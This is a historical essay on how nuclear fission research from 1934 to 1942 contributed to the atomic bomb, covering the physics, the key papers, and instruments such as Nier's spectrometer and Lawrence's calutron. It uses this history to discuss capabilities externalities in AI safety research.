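# How research not aimed at weapons contributes to them: nuclear fission and its lessons for AI safety research

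## The question and the physics it needs

Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, helped to explain nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39. Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones. The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 got their energy from it, so Meitner had supplied some of the understanding that their builders needed, although she refused an invitation to work on the atomic bomb in 1943. *Lise Meitner and the Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Sime, 1998) describes the discovery as a complete surprise that no physical theory had predicted. Its discoverers did not know it would lead to bombs or power plants.

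The first atomic bombs came less than seven years after chemical experiments in Berlin revealed nuclear fission. Historians can follow most of the steps in published papers, letters and interviews, so fission is a good case for studying how research contributes to weapons it was not aimed at.

### Cause, difference and blame

People who argue about such research often treat three separate questions as one: whether the work caused the weapon, in the sense that the weapon's builders relied on it; how much difference it made, given what other people would have done without it; and whether its author is to blame.

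For fission, the question of cause is the easy one, since nobody seriously disputes that physics research contributed to the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote after the war that the decisive physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals", as Time's *Expiation* reported.

Difference is harder to judge, because a result can help cause something that would have happened anyway. In early 1939, a group in Paris and a group at Columbia University in New York each found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons. Weart shows in *Scientists with a secret* that they made the discovery independently. All later work on reactors and bombs built on this finding. But if either group had not made it, physicists would probably have learned it from the other within weeks.

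Blame depends on further facts: what the author knew or could have guessed, what else the author could have done, and whether it was wrong to build the weapon at all. People may also blame someone whose choice made almost no difference, such as an eager recruit who joins a weapons project when ten equally good candidates are waiting for the same post.

Accounts of the bomb began to mix cause with blame early. After Hiroshima, as The Wire Science recounts, *Time* magazine called Meitner a "pioneer contributor to the atomic bomb", which is defensible as a statement about cause but badly misleading about what she did in the war. Kant (2022), in *Research and Use of Nuclear Energy*, quotes a more careful version from the German philosopher K. M. Meyer-Abich, who argued that the bomb was a direct result of basic research and that everyone who contributed to the discovery of fission is therefore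 "jointly responsible" for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Kant agrees, but getting from cause to blame requires some claim about what the discoverers could have foreseen in 1938, and on Sime's account they foresaw nothing.

Meitner treated cause and blame as separate questions. In 1946 she told an interviewer, "You must not blame us scientists", but acknowledged that "war technicians" had used "our discoveries" (Today in Science History, *Lise Meitner Quotes*). In *Nuclear Fission*, a study of how scientists reacted to the news in 1939, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) decline either to hold the scientists morally responsible or to absolve them. That seems a sensible place to start, at least until we have examined the evidence on what the research caused and what difference it made.

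### Terms

Basic research aims to understand something, with no application set in advance. Studies of defence funding call it "undirected" or "non-mission" research. Nuclear physics before 1939 fits this description well. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said in 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". In the same lecture, which Kant quotes, he called his interest in the subject "purely scientific". Kant also repeats a remark attributed to the physicist Max von Laue, that you don't make an invention you don't want to make. Kant points out that the remark is about inventions, not discoveries. An inventor usually knows what the invention is for, but someone who bombards uranium to see what happens often doesn't know what the results could be used for.

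Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both a peaceful purpose and a harmful one. For example, a study of how cheap door locks fail helps both locksmiths and burglars. This definition assumes that people can agree on which uses are harmful. Kant objects that in practice each side in a conflict has considered its own nuclear weapons good and the enemy's evil, and that countries disagree even about nuclear power. Germany judged the side effects bad enough to give it up, while other countries are still building plants.

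Spillover is the movement of results, people or tools from the work they were intended for into other work. A restaurant's recipes, cook or used oven can all end up at a rival. These routes differ, since every kitchen in town can use a recipe at once, while a cook can work in only one at a time and can refuse to move.

The counterfactual contribution of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Someone who presses the button for a lift causes the lift to come, but if another person was already reaching for the button, the counterfactual contribution is that the lift comes a second or so sooner.

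The last term, "capabilities externality", comes from artificial intelligence. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what its makers want. A capabilities externality is an increase in capabilities as a side effect of research meant to make AI safer. In a roughly similar way, an engineer who designs better brakes to prevent crashes also makes it practical to sell faster cars. The word "externality" is borrowed from economics, where it means a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the smoke from a factory. Good intentions did not keep fission research out of weapons. People who work on AI safety argue about that history because their own research may speed up the systems they worry about, and they want to know how far the comparison holds.

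### Nuclei, isotopes and fission

The nucleus at the centre of an atom contains protons, which have a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which have none. The number of protons determines the element, and every uranium nucleus has 92. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Physicists label an isotope by its mass number, the sum of its protons and neutrons. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, explains this convention in its background chapter (Atomic Archive's copy). Natural uranium is 99.27% uranium-238 (U-238), which has 146 neutrons, and only 0.72% uranium-235 (U-235), which has 143.

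James Chadwick identified the neutron at Cambridge in 1932. As Badash and colleagues explain, the neutron was a very good probe because it has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it as they do protons. Physicists soon began firing neutrons at one element after another. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had worked with Meitner in Berlin until she fled, found barium, which has 56 protons, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Until then every known nuclear reaction had changed a nucleus only slightly, and nobody could see how uranium might turn into something so much lighter.

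Meitner and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, gave the explanation in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939). They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, but electric charge works against it, and by their rough estimate the surface tension of a nucleus should vanish at around 100 protons. Uranium, with 92, is close to that limit. A captured neutron can therefore make the drop wobble until it stretches, narrows at the waist and divides. The two halves then fly apart because both are positively charged.

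Meitner and Frisch estimated that the two halves of a split nucleus fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. Physicists use the electronvolt to measure the energy of single particles, and burning one carbon atom releases about four. *An Act of Creation* (Stuewer, 2013) reconstructs how they reached the figure during a walk in the Swedish snow. Meitner used the masses of nuclei, many of which she knew from memory, to estimate how much mass would disappear in the split. Frisch calculated the energy from the electrical repulsion between two touching halves. Both got about 200 MeV, which was good reason to believe that the nucleus had split in two.

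The University of Iowa's textbook chapter *Fission* calculates the energy released when U-238 splits into strontium-95, xenon-140 and three neutrons. The nucleus starts with a mass of 238.050784 atomic mass units (u), and the products add up to 237.866993 u. The missing 0.183791 u is less than a thousandth of the original mass. Under Einstein's relation E = mc², 1 u is equivalent to 931.5 MeV, so the split releases 0.183791 × 931.5 ≈ 171 MeV. Uranium can split in many ways, and the average for U-235 is about 200 MeV.

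The two isotopes behave very differently when a neutron hits them. Nuclei bind an extra neutron more strongly when it makes their number of neutrons even. U-235 has an odd number, so a captured neutron adds about 2 MeV more energy than it would to a nucleus with an even number, and this is often enough to split it. U-238, the common isotope, has an even number and usually just keeps the neutron, which makes it nearly useless as a fuel itself. But it then becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239, which in turn decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.4 days. Plutonium-239 hardly exists in nature, but it has an odd number of neutrons (145) and splits about as readily as U-235, so U-238 is the raw material for another fuel.

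### Why one neutron per fission is not enough

A chain reaction is a process in which neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. Each fission uses up one neutron and must produce more than one, on average, to keep the process going, because some neutrons never cause a fission. The Smyth report (MIT OpenCourseWare copy) lists four things that can happen to a neutron in a lump of uranium: it can split a uranium nucleus, be absorbed by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or escape through the surface. The reaction sustains itself only if the fissions produce at least as many neutrons as all four processes remove.

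The bookkeeping fits in one line. Let ν be the average number of neutrons that a fission releases, and f the fraction of neutrons that go on to cause another fission. Each round of fissions then leads to a next round k times as large, where

k = ν × f.

If k is below 1, the reaction dies out; at exactly 1 it runs steadily, and above 1 it grows. If ν were 1, any loss of neutrons would put k below 1. Weart gives the true value of ν for uranium as about 2.5, so the reaction keeps going as long as more than 40% of the neutrons cause a fission. The Columbia group's first estimate in 1939 was about two, which would raise the requirement to 50%, and a chain reaction looked only barely possible to them.

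Much of early reactor physics was an effort to raise f. A larger amount of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, and the smallest amount that can sustain a reaction is the critical mass. Purer materials absorb fewer neutrons. The remaining large loss is to U-238, and a moderator reduces it by slowing the neutrons. Neutrons leave a fission with energies of around 1 MeV, but U-235 captures them far more readily when they have slowed to a fraction of one electronvolt. Moderators such as graphite, water and heavy water contain light nuclei, and a neutron loses more speed bouncing off a light nucleus than a heavy one, much as a billiard ball loses more speed to another ball than to the cushion. The rare U-235 captures enough slow neutrons that even natural uranium can sustain a reaction, provided the moderator itself absorbs few. Operators hold a reactor's k at 1 with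 rods of neutron-absorbing material.

### Two calculations

How much energy is there in one kilogram of U-235, if every nucleus splits? The University of Iowa chapter works it out in three steps. A mole of U-235, the chemist's standard count of 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, weighs 235.04 grams, so a kilogram holds 1000 / 235.04 ≈ 4.25 moles. That makes

4.25 × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei.

Each releases 200 MeV, and one MeV is 1.60 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The total is

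2.56 × 10²⁴ × 200 × 1.60 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 8.2 × 10¹³ joules,

about the energy in 14,000 barrels of crude oil. IPFM's *Explosive chain reaction*, a short explainer from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, puts a kilogram at 18,000 tons of the explosive TNT. (The joule figure converts to nearer 20,000 tons. Part of the 200 MeV comes out only later, as the fragments decay, and does not add to a blast.)

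The other calculation asks how long a chain reaction takes to get through that many nuclei. Suppose it starts from a single fission and k is 2, so that each round is twice the size of the one before. After 10 doublings a round contains about a thousand fissions, after 20 about a million, and after n doublings 2ⁿ. To find when one round reaches the number of nuclei in the kilogram, set 2ⁿ = 2.56 × 10²⁴ and take logarithms:

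n = log(2.56 × 10²⁴) / log 2 ≈ 24.41 / 0.301 ≈ 81.

The earlier rounds together split almost as many nuclei as the latest round. Counting them, 80 doublings are enough to split 2.4 × 10²⁴ nuclei, or about 94% of the kilogram. IPFM also gives a figure of 80 and adds that the doublings can take place within a millionth of a second. The last ten release 99.9% of the energy. This calculation is idealised, because a real explosion scatters the uranium before all of it has split.

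The result is extremely sensitive to k. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons and k is 0.9, about 220 are left after 80 rounds. If k is 1, there are still a million. If k is 2, the uranium would run out before the 80th round. The number of neutrons released per fission therefore determined whether fission was a laboratory curiosity or a source of power and explosions. Meitner and Frisch's paper gave the energy released, 200 MeV, but not the number of neutrons. They expected the fragments to lose their surplus neutrons through beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton. Their paper appeared on 11 February 1939, and by the middle of March the groups in Paris and New York had both detected neutrons released by fission.

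## Published results: what each fission paper gave to weapon builders

To build an atomic bomb, someone in 1933 would first have had to learn how to penetrate a nucleus, which element to use, how much energy to expect, whether the reaction could sustain itself and which isotope was responsible. By September 1939, physicists had answered all five questions in ordinary journals, though most were trying to learn something else.

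### Tools: artificial radioactivity and slow neutrons, 1934

In January 1934 Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie announced in Paris that they could make ordinary elements radioactive. They had been studying positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons, for clues to what nuclei consist of. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* (2025) recounts that they exposed aluminium foil to alpha particles (helium nuclei) from polonium and were astonished that the foil went on radiating after they took the polonium away. The obvious use was in medicine, since doctors could now hope for radioactive versions of many elements. But in his 1935 Nobel lecture, Joliot also predicted that scientists would learn to cause explosive transmutations, which might spread through matter as chain reactions.

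Few alpha particles reach a nucleus, because nuclei repel them, as they repel protons. Badash and colleagues cite Rutherford's figure that only about one in a hundred million protons fired at lithium hit a nucleus, so the experimenter put in far more energy than came out. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome got around the repulsion by using neutrons. They worked through the periodic table looking for new radioactive isotopes, and found that slow neutrons were better at producing them than fast ones. Rutherford, who had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", told an audience in 1936 that this opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow neutrons in quantity with little energy.

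Fermi's group also bombarded uranium with neutrons. They obtained several unfamiliar radioactive substances and thought that some were elements heavier than uranium, a mistake that other laboratories built on for four years. A would-be bomb builder therefore knew to use slow neutrons but not what to aim them at. In 1934, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau described the kind of reaction that was still missing, one that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons.

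### The element and the energy: December 1938 to February 1939

The target turned up in an experiment about radium. Hahn and Strassmann (1939), in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, set out to identify three radioactive substances that they had made by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They took them for isotopes of radium, with half-lives of about 14 minutes, 86 minutes and 250 to 300 hours. (A half-life is the time in which half of a substance decays.)

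Hahn and Strassmann had far too few atoms to see or weigh, so they added barium, which behaves much like radium and carries it out of solution. The established way to separate the two afterwards was to crystallise barium bromide, because radium concentrates in the crystals. This time the radioactivity stayed evenly spread through the barium. As a check, they mixed in a known isotope of radium, which concentrated as usual while their own substance, in the same solution, did not. They wrote that as chemists they ought to call the substance barium, but because they worked close to physics, they could not yet bring themselves to take "such a drastic step".

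Leo Szilard's reaction shows how useful this result was to someone already thinking about bombs. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and patented the idea, but he did not know which element would sustain one. Neither beryllium nor indium worked. In the last days of 1938, Badash and colleagues report, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, and asked it to withdraw the patent. A month later, after getting the German paper, he cabled London to disregard his letter.

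The barium alone did not show that splitting uranium releases much energy. Meitner and Frisch estimated the release at 200 MeV per nucleus. In *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, Frisch (1939) reasoned that if uranium nuclei were splitting, fragments with energies of up to 100 MeV should fly out. On 13 January he found the large electrical pulses that such fragments would cause in a detector. Physicists at Columbia soon measured the fragments' kinetic energy at about 175 MeV. These results confirmed the large energy release but did not show whether one fission could cause another.

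### How many neutrons?

Joliot read Hahn and Strassmann's paper on 16 January and concluded at once that fission should also release free neutrons. In 1964, his assistant Lew Kowarski described the search for them in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski’s Interview*. Joliot tried to count them and failed, because the neutrons used to cause fission drown out the few that it adds.

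His team then ran two experiments side by side. Hans von Halban, who had more experience with slow neutrons, made a finer count of neutrons to see whether adding uranium raised the total. Kowarski proposed sending in slow neutrons and using a detector that registered only fast ones, so that any it registered must have come from the uranium. Halban's experiment gave a result about eight days before Fermi, by then at Columbia, got his, and Kowarski's gave one about eight days after Fermi's.

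In *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (1939), Szilard and Zinn, working at Columbia, used the same method as Kowarski. They placed 2,300 grams of uranium oxide near a source of neutrons slowed by paraffin wax, with a helium-filled chamber to detect fast neutrons. They saw about 5 pulses a minute when a sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, shielded the uranium, and about 50 when they removed it. They attributed the extra 45 to neutrons from fission.

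To get from there to a number per fission, they needed to know how many fissions were taking place. They lined a second chamber with uranium oxide and counted 45 fissions a minute. Fragments can escape only from a thin surface layer, which by their estimate weighed 0.13 grams, so the full 2,300 grams should produce

45 × 2,300 / 0.13 ≈ 800,000 fissions a minute.

The helium chamber caught only a tiny share of the neutrons from these fissions. Szilard and Zinn allowed for its size, its position and the chance that a neutron would hit a helium nucleus, and arrived at about two neutrons per fission. They called this "only a rough estimate" because they did not know well how the chance of hitting helium varied with the neutron's energy. Fermi's group, in the same building, got a consistent result by a different method.

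The published letter does not mention a chain reaction, though Szilard was preoccupied with the idea. The Department of Energy's short biography *Leo Szilard* quotes him recalling that on the night of the experiment he was nearly sure "the world was headed for grief".

The Paris team sent a second paper to *Nature* on 7 April, and it appeared on 22 April. It gave a new estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true value is 2.5, so the Columbia figure was about a fifth too low and the middle of the Paris range was two-fifths too high.

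A difference of this size mattered a great deal because uranium wastes some of the neutrons it absorbs. Measurements collected by Bohr and Wheeler (1939), in *The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission*, indicated that slow neutrons cause fission in natural uranium about twice as often as it simply captures them. About two in three absorbed neutrons therefore do something useful. If a fraction g of the neutrons slow down and end up in uranium, the fraction f that cause another fission is g × 2/3, and k = ν × f becomes

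k = ν × g × 2/3.

For k to reach 1, g must be at least 1.5/ν. At 1.5 neutrons per fission, a natural-uranium reactor would work only if it lost no neutrons, so nobody could build one. At two neutrons per fission it can lose 25% of them, at 2.5 it can lose 40%, and at 3.5 it can lose 57%. Physicists who believed the Paris estimate would have expected to achieve a chain reaction with fairly ordinary materials.

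In Columbia's next experiment, described in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939) measured how many neutrons uranium emits for each slow neutron it absorbs, rather than for each fission. They put a neutron source in the middle of a tank with 540 litres of manganese sulphate solution and surrounded it with 52 cans, either empty or holding about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide in all. Manganese becomes radioactive in proportion to the number of slow neutrons around it, so they could stir the solution and measure the radioactivity of a sample to find the total number of slow neutrons.

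With uranium in the cans, the total was about 10% higher. A separate test showed that the uranium absorbed about half as many slow neutrons as the source emitted. If uranium emits η neutrons for each one it absorbs, the gain is 0.5 × (η − 1) = 0.1, which gives η = 1.2. The experimenters raised this to perhaps 1.5, to allow for neutrons that the uranium had captured before they had fully slowed.

In the paper, published on 1 August 1939, Anderson and colleagues stated that a chain reaction could be maintained if something slowed the neutrons without absorbing many. They could not tell whether water would work, even in the best mixture with uranium. Hydrogen absorbs neutrons, so too much water stops the reaction. With too little water, the neutrons slow down less quickly, and uranium captures more of them before they are slow. Anyone who read this a month before the war knew to look for a better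 moderator than water.

### Which uranium: Bohr and Wheeler

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose work on nuclei Meitner and Frisch had used, suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope U-235. He and John Wheeler, a young physicist at Princeton, published the full argument on 1 September. They wanted a theory to explain the measurements from several laboratories, including the different behaviour of uranium and thorium.

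Bohr and Wheeler concluded by elimination that U-238 absorbs neutrons with energies around 25 electronvolts without splitting. Uranium absorbs these neutrons very strongly, and chemists had found that the result was a uranium isotope with a half-life of 23 minutes, with no noticeable amount of fission products. U-235 makes up only one uranium atom in 139. To account for so much absorption, each of its nuclei would have to present a target more than ten times as large as theory allows at that energy.

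Slower neutrons cause fission, but neutrons at 25 electronvolts yielded no fission products, which suggested that U-238 was not the isotope splitting. That left U-234 and U-235. Only one uranium atom in 17,000 is U-234, and it could explain the measurements only if its energy levels were implausibly close together, so the isotope had to be U-235.

They also calculated that a neutron joining U-235 contributes about 6.4 MeV, while the nucleus needs only a little over 5 MeV to divide. A neutron joining U-238 contributes 5.2 MeV, but that nucleus needs about 6 MeV, so only a fast neutron brings enough extra energy to split it.

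Bohr and Wheeler's paper was probably the most useful of the year to a weapon builder. It identified U-235 as the isotope to collect and indicated roughly how readily it reacts. If the one nucleus in 139 that is U-235 is responsible for all the slow-neutron fission in natural uranium, each such nucleus must present a target about 150 times its own area. The energies in the paper also imply that a neutron of any speed can split U-235, so a lump of the pure isotope would need no moderator. Bohr and Wheeler were explaining laboratory measurements and drew no conclusion about explosives.

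Their result could also discourage people, because the isotopes of an element are almost identical chemically, so chemists could not separate U-235 by their usual methods. Badash and colleagues note that it took until 1940 for Alfred Nier at the University of Minnesota to isolate enough of it to confirm that Bohr was right.

### What the paper of 22 April set off

The second Paris paper had the clearest political consequences. Weart credits it with convincing many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and with starting official research in Britain and Germany. In Britain, the physicist George P. Thomson decided to warn his government and began to experiment with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth of Hamburg wrote to the War Office. Weart suggests that the paper may also have prompted letters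 about uranium that Igor Kurchatov and others sent to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about this time.

The website Weapons and Warfare quotes Harteck and Groth as predicting "an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than the conventional ones". They added that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. Over the following months, German officials gathered uranium and laboratory equipment and banned the export of uranium compounds.

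One paper probably didn't cause all of this. Harteck and Groth dated their letter 24 April, two days after *Nature* published the Paris estimate. Joos seems to have written on the 22nd, the day it appeared, after his colleague Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on a "uranium burner". All three may have been responding to the March papers, or to the general excitement, as much as to the new estimate. Weart's broader claim, that open publication got governments involved, doesn't depend on which papers they had read.

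The paper affected weapons work much more by drawing governments' attention than by adding knowledge, of which it added little. The Paris team had already reported in March that fission releases neutrons, and the *Physical Review* had printed Columbia's estimate of how many on 15 April. The new paper gave a second estimate, which was less accurate than Columbia's. Szilard and Zinn were already preparing a more accurate measurement, and any project that built a reactor would have found out for itself how many neutrons it had to spare.

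The effect on attention was much larger, and the error probably helped. A figure of three or four, from a Nobel laureate's laboratory, made a chain reaction look likely, whereas a figure of two would have left a cautious physicist unsure whether to raise it with officials. American newspapers had carried stories about atomic energy since January, and a news agency, Science Service, had put the possibility of an explosive chain reaction in a headline in February. According to Weart, though, official programmes began only after scientists who understood the papers wrote to people they could reach in government.

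The same thing happened in the United States, more slowly. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, cited "the work of Joliot in France as well as Fermi and Szilard in America", as Physics Today points out. Szilard helped draft the letter and could draw on his own unpublished ideas, but the evidence it cited was published work. Roosevelt received it on 11 October and set up a committee on uranium, which met ten days later. Although the letter had got the government's attention, the committee then did very little for months.

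### What the open papers left out

Weart divides the discoveries behind the bomb into published and unpublished ones. The published list ends with the identification of U-235. The table compares the four unpublished discoveries with what journal readers could have known by the autumn of 1939.

| Unpublished discovery | Who made it, and when | What was already in print |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor will work if someone finds a suitable moderator | Szilard; the Paris team; Werner Heisenberg in Germany; several Soviet groups; June 1939 to February 1940 | The general claim, in Anderson and colleagues, without a design |
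| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940 | Doubts about water |
| A reactor can make plutonium, which is fissionable | Louis Turner at Princeton, spring 1940 | Evidence that U-238 captures neutrons and becomes U-239 |
| It is possible to isolate enough U-235 for a bomb | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, spring 1940 | The role of U-235, in Bohr and Wheeler, without a critical mass |

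The result in the first row was less secret than Weart's heading suggests. Szilard and others withheld detailed calculations, but the central claim had been in the *Physical Review* since August 1939. Physicists in four countries reached the same conclusion within about eight months, which suggests that the published papers were enough for them to work it out.

Much of the basis for plutonium was also in print. Meitner and Frisch wrote in their February 1939 paper that one of the substances found in bombarded uranium was probably U-239, and that it must turn into the next heavier element. Bohr and Wheeler had shown how to estimate whether a heavy nucleus would split. Turner then followed the decay one step further and asked whether the product would be fissionable. In Weart's view, even Turner did not realise that he had found the easiest route to a bomb.

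Nobody had published a calculation of how much pure U-235 an explosion would require. Bohr and Wheeler's theory gave physicists reason to attempt one, but Frisch and Peierls were the first on Weart's list to arrive at an amount small enough to be worth separating. By the end of 1939, the journals contained most of the physical premises for both kinds of bomb. They lacked a good measurement for carbon and two inferences that a competent nuclear physicist could have made. They also contained almost none of the engineering needed to separate isotopes by the kilogram, purify graphite by the ton or extract plutonium from spent fuel.

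### What the physicists expected

Weart reports that Joliot's team thought industrial energy from reactors was a much nearer prospect than weapons. In 1939 they applied for patents on a reactor that used cadmium to control the reaction and a fluid to carry the heat to a turbine. Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists generally thought that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation.

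In May 1939, Adler and von Halban (1939) warned readers of *Nature*, in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*, that a system with a high concentration of uranium might explode. But their subject was how to control the reaction, and they discussed an explosion as something that could go wrong with a power source.

Physicists who imagined a bomb in early 1939 thought it would need many tons of natural uranium. No aircraft of the time could have carried one, and it was far from clear that it would explode with much force. If that was the only possible weapon, publishing a neutron count did not look dangerous, because it would help people build reactors, and the crisis in Europe would be over before anyone could turn the result into a bomb. Szilard begged the French physicists to withhold their results, but they saw this as a real sacrifice to prevent a remote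 harm.

Weart judges that they were "entirely correct" about the bomb they had in mind, since only separated U-235 or plutonium would work as the explosive. Their mistake was to judge the danger of publishing by the only design they could picture. This was understandable in April, when few people had thought about separating isotopes in bulk and nobody had discovered plutonium, but it was harder to defend a few months later. According to Physics Today, Joliot, Halban and Kowarski had recognised by the summer and autumn that their reactor would need either heavy water or uranium with a larger share of U-235. They wanted the enriched uranium for a power station, but a plant that can enrich uranium slightly can also enrich it enough for a bomb if more stages are added.

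## People and instruments that moved from laboratories to weapons projects

By the end of 1939, readers of physics journals could know that a bomb might need U-235, but not how to collect it. In the United States, much of the answer came from machines already in university laboratories and from people who had learned to run them on academic problems. A machine or a chemist, unlike a published result, can serve only one project at a time, so the weapons projects that used them took them away from other work.

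### A spectrometer for dating rocks

Nier, the Minnesota physicist who isolated the first useful sample of U-235, began studying uranium to help date minerals. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of the two in a mineral show its age, but the calculation requires knowing how much of the uranium is U-235. Nier measured this at Harvard in the late 1930s with a mass spectrometer. The instrument gives atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of light atoms more sharply than those of heavy ones. The isotopes land in different places, and the current at each place shows how many atoms are arriving. In *Alfred Nier's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project, recorded in 1964), he recalled finding that one uranium atom in 139 was U-235. Bohr and Wheeler used the same ratio when they argued that U-235 was the isotope that slow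 neutrons split.

Fermi was not convinced and thought the isotope undergoing fission might be U-238. At a meeting in Washington in April 1939, he and John Dunning, a neutron physicist at Columbia, asked Nier to separate the isotopes so that someone could test each one. Nier spent much of the winter trying with a gaseous uranium compound, but stray gas settled on the collecting plates and swamped the few atoms he had separated. In February 1940 he went back to the solid compounds left over from his work on minerals and built a new instrument in about ten days, using a glass tube made by the university's glassblower.

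The separation worked at once. *Tate Laboratory of Physics*, a historical note from the American Physical Society, dates it to 28 and 29 February. Nier attached the samples to the margin of a handwritten letter and mailed it to Dunning, whose group bombarded them with neutrons from Columbia's cyclotron. Within days the group had confirmed that U-235 was responsible for fission by slow neutrons.

Nier's samples were just visible as a slight discolouration on the metal. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history of the bomb programme, a single spectrometer of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. His instrument was far more useful for measurement, the purpose he had designed it for. Groups trying other ways of separating uranium needed to know whether they were succeeding, and in 1941 only Nier could tell them. By the summer of 1942 he and a few assistants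 in their early twenties had built seven more spectrometers. One assistant took instruments to the University of Virginia and another took two to Columbia. General Electric then made more copies from Nier's prototype.

Nier also turned the spectrometer into a leak detector for the plants. An operator sprayed helium on the outside of a pipe while pumping out the inside, and a spectrometer tuned to helium detected any that leaked in. Other laboratories had already used their spectrometers this way, but nobody had built one that workers could wheel around a factory. Nier said that in all this work he was "much more of an engineer" than a physicist.

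### From the cyclotron to the calutron

A cyclotron uses a large magnet to bend the path of charged particles into a circle and gives them an electrical push every half-turn, so they spiral outwards and come out fast enough to penetrate atomic nuclei. Ernest Lawrence had developed it at Berkeley for nuclear physics and, increasingly, for medicine. In April 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation pledged $1.4 million for a new one with a magnet 184 inches across. Berkeley Lab's *Deflecting Physics for War* recounts that by the spring of 1941 the laboratory could not get the steel for it. The steel came in January 1942, after the government had accepted the magnet as part of the war effort.

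Lawrence wanted to use the magnet to separate uranium in bulk by Nier's method. Most physicists expected this to fail, according to Berkeley Lab's *The Calutron*, because charged atoms repel one another, so a beam strong enough to be useful should spread out until the isotopes overlapped. But Lawrence had seen dense beams of positive particles leave his cyclotrons without dispersing, and guessed that negative particles formed in the remaining air were holding them together.

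Late in 1941 Lawrence's staff tested the idea with the magnet from an older 37-inch cyclotron they hardly needed any more. By Nier's account, they essentially built a larger copy of his instrument and put it inside the magnet. Nier spent about ten days in Berkeley helping them and got home three days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. By March 1942 they had enriched a sample of uranium fivefold. Lawrence called the machine a calutron, after California. Having a working machine mattered when methods were being chosen in mid-1942, because no reactor worked yet.

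How much was still missing? The British estimated in 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of U-235. At 27,000 years per gram, that is

27,000 × 10,000 = 270 million spectrometer-years,

so 270 million of the 1940 instruments would have needed a year to produce it. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ended up with nine first-stage "racetracks" of 96 tanks and six second-stage ones of 36, or 1,080 tanks in all. If those tanks had had to do the whole job in a year, each would have had to do the work of about 250,000 spectrometers. This is only a rough guide, since the real plant needed more uranium and later received some that other plants had already partly enriched. But it gives a fair idea of how far a proof of principle was from a factory.

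Berkeley's physicists closed part of the gap by designing stronger beams and better collectors. Closing the rest required industry and the government. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, borrowed 14,700 tons of silver from a government vault because there was not enough copper for the magnet coils. He skipped the planned pilot plant, and the first racetracks broke down in 1943. Tennessee Eastman, which operated the plant, sent hundreds of trainees to Berkeley and later ran the machines around the clock, mostly with women at the controls. Even in 1944, only 4 or 5% of the U-235 that went into the second stage came out as product.

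Nearly all the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb passed through those second-stage calutrons, though diffusion plants supplied some of the feed. British experts had dismissed the electromagnetic method in 1941, and someone without Lawrence's spare cyclotron to test it in would probably not have pressed the government to adopt it.

### Plutonium in a briefcase

At Berkeley, Edwin McMillan studied the fragments of fission by spreading uranium oxide on paper and exposing it to neutrons produced with the 37-inch cyclotron. The fragments should have flown out of the paper, but two radioactive substances stayed behind, with half-lives of 23 minutes and 2.3 days. The 23-minute substance was U-239, which Hahn, Meitner and Strassmann had made in Berlin without detecting its decay product, element 93. In *Lise Meitner*, his Royal Society memoir of his aunt, Frisch (1970) says they missed element 93 because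 the walls of their counters were too thick for its weak radiation to get through.

In 1940 McMillan made more of the 2.3-day substance with the newer 60-inch cyclotron. He and Philip Abelson, a visiting physicist, showed that it was element 93, now called neptunium, and McMillan noticed that it decayed into something else. He then left to work on radar. The chemist Glenn Seaborg took over the search for the decay product with McMillan's consent. Seaborg's group first made a short-lived isotope of element 94, plutonium, and used it to learn the element's chemistry. This let them concentrate the longer-lived plutonium-239, and by May 1941 they had shown that it is fissionable, as Turner had suspected at Princeton a year earlier.

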